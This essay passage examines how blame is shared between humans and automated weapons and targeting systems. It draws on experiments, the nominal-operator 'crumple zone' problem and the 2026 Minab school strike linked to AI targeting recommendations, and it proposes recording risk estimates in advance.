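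Experiments suggest that people sometimes blame humans and machines differently for similar failures. In a 2020 article, Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal accidents in cars driven jointly by a person and a machine. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the person. In an earlier pair of experiments with 316 people, Bertram Malle and colleagues used a dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save several. People expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human, and blamed the robot more if it did nothing. If that carries over to weapons, a navy would get less sympathy for an automatic gun that held its fire than for a sailor who hesitated. But people may judge real naval failures differently from imagined accidents and trolley problems.

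Handing a task to a machine can also loosen the owner's standards. Nils Köbis, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could give a machine a general goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, at most about 16 percent were honest, and hardly any had to tell the machine to lie. A commander who tells a targeting system to favour speed over accuracy is in a similar position, although the experiment involved only small sums of money.

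This makes a nominal human in the loop attractive to an organisation for the wrong reason. If an operator takes the blame for two failures out of three, the invented officer's risk from automation falls to a third. If there were no operator and the navy dismissed officers for a slow defence in 0.8 percent of campaigns, the officer's interest would match the navy's exactly. With the operator, the same dismissal rate leads the officer to accept a failure chance of up to 2.4 percent.

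A person who takes responsibility is not always a crumple zone. Ramos, the platoon leader whose order led to two Rangers being wounded in 2009, immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He knew what evidence he had and could have refused to fire, so the blame fell on the person who had control. An operator with five seconds to decide and one recommendation on a screen knows much less about the evidence and has much less ability to refuse.

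### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Erfan (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

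Most of what is known about the cause comes from Bloomberg, which in September cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline mentions only the AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the school as a target.

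A system that works from old data can recommend a school as a target without malfunctioning in the usual sense. People decided how often to update the data, cut the staff who protect civilians, and let software do work that had taken analysts hours. The crew that launched the missiles may have had no way to notice any of this.

Almost everyone involved has put the responsibility elsewhere. President Trump publicly blamed Iran before the investigation was finished. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive had said in June that a human always does, and that he did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played.

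A human decision does not clear the software of blame, because the person may have approved a recommendation with no means of checking it. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. The attention each target got depends on how many people worked on the targets and how early they started. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in March a Ukrainian drone developer was already calling the school strike an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

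The Pentagon could answer most of these questions. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked to receive them within a week (ARY News, 2026, *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded*). In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). It still had not published them by 26 November, more than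 three weeks after the vote.

The public does not know who approved the target, how long that person had to decide, or whether the screen showed how old the data were. Those facts would show whether the operators deserve the blame or are about to take it for a failure they had little control over. They would also help other commanders estimate how often such a system fails.

### Writing the estimates down first

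The simplest remedy is for the officer to write down, before deciding, the expected loss from waiting for human approval and the expected loss from the system's failures, with a range for each and any extra weight on self-inflicted harm. If the gun later shot down an airliner, investigators could ask whether the estimates had been reasonable, instead of judging the decision by its outcome. The record would also protect an officer who kept the gun off and lost a ship.

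This would help honest officers most, because someone who wants a particular answer can choose estimates to produce it. The loss from delay is especially easy to inflate because nobody can observe what would have happened. A second person should therefore make the estimates separately, and someone should later compare them with the results. Requiring a signature does little by itself. For example, Knight Capital's chief executive had certified the firm's controls a few months before they failed.

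Organisations would also have to count losses from delay and from malfunction in the same way. Investigators would ask after every successful enemy attack whether an available automatic system would have stopped it, and after every wrongful shot by a machine whether a person would have fired too. Some answers would be ranges, as with the Stark, where an automatic gun might have saved 37 people or none. Reporting a wide range is still better than giving no estimate, because people tend to treat a missing estimate as zero.

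The count would probably have changed the argument in both directions. Hegseth's monthly report measures speed but not failures. The repository in the Senate committee's draft bill would collect failures and leave out the harm from delay, so an official who saw only one of the two would learn to fear only one kind of loss.

Neither remedy deals with the crumple zone. That would require recording who decided how many targets each operator handled, how long they had for each and which tests to skip, so that responsibility stays with the people who had a real choice. Someone outside the chain of command would also need to see the record, because a record the organisation can withhold mainly protects the organisation.

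Armed forces could check whether they punish wrongful shots or slow defences more by listing past incidents of each kind with similar numbers of deaths and comparing how often someone was disciplined, and at what rank. If officers were usually punished for wrongful shots and rarely for slow defences, their estimates would probably be too pessimistic about automation. If the reverse were true, as the Stark and Vincennes incidents suggest, their estimates would probably be too optimistic. If most of those punished were operators, the people who set the policy would have little reason to worry about being punished for either.
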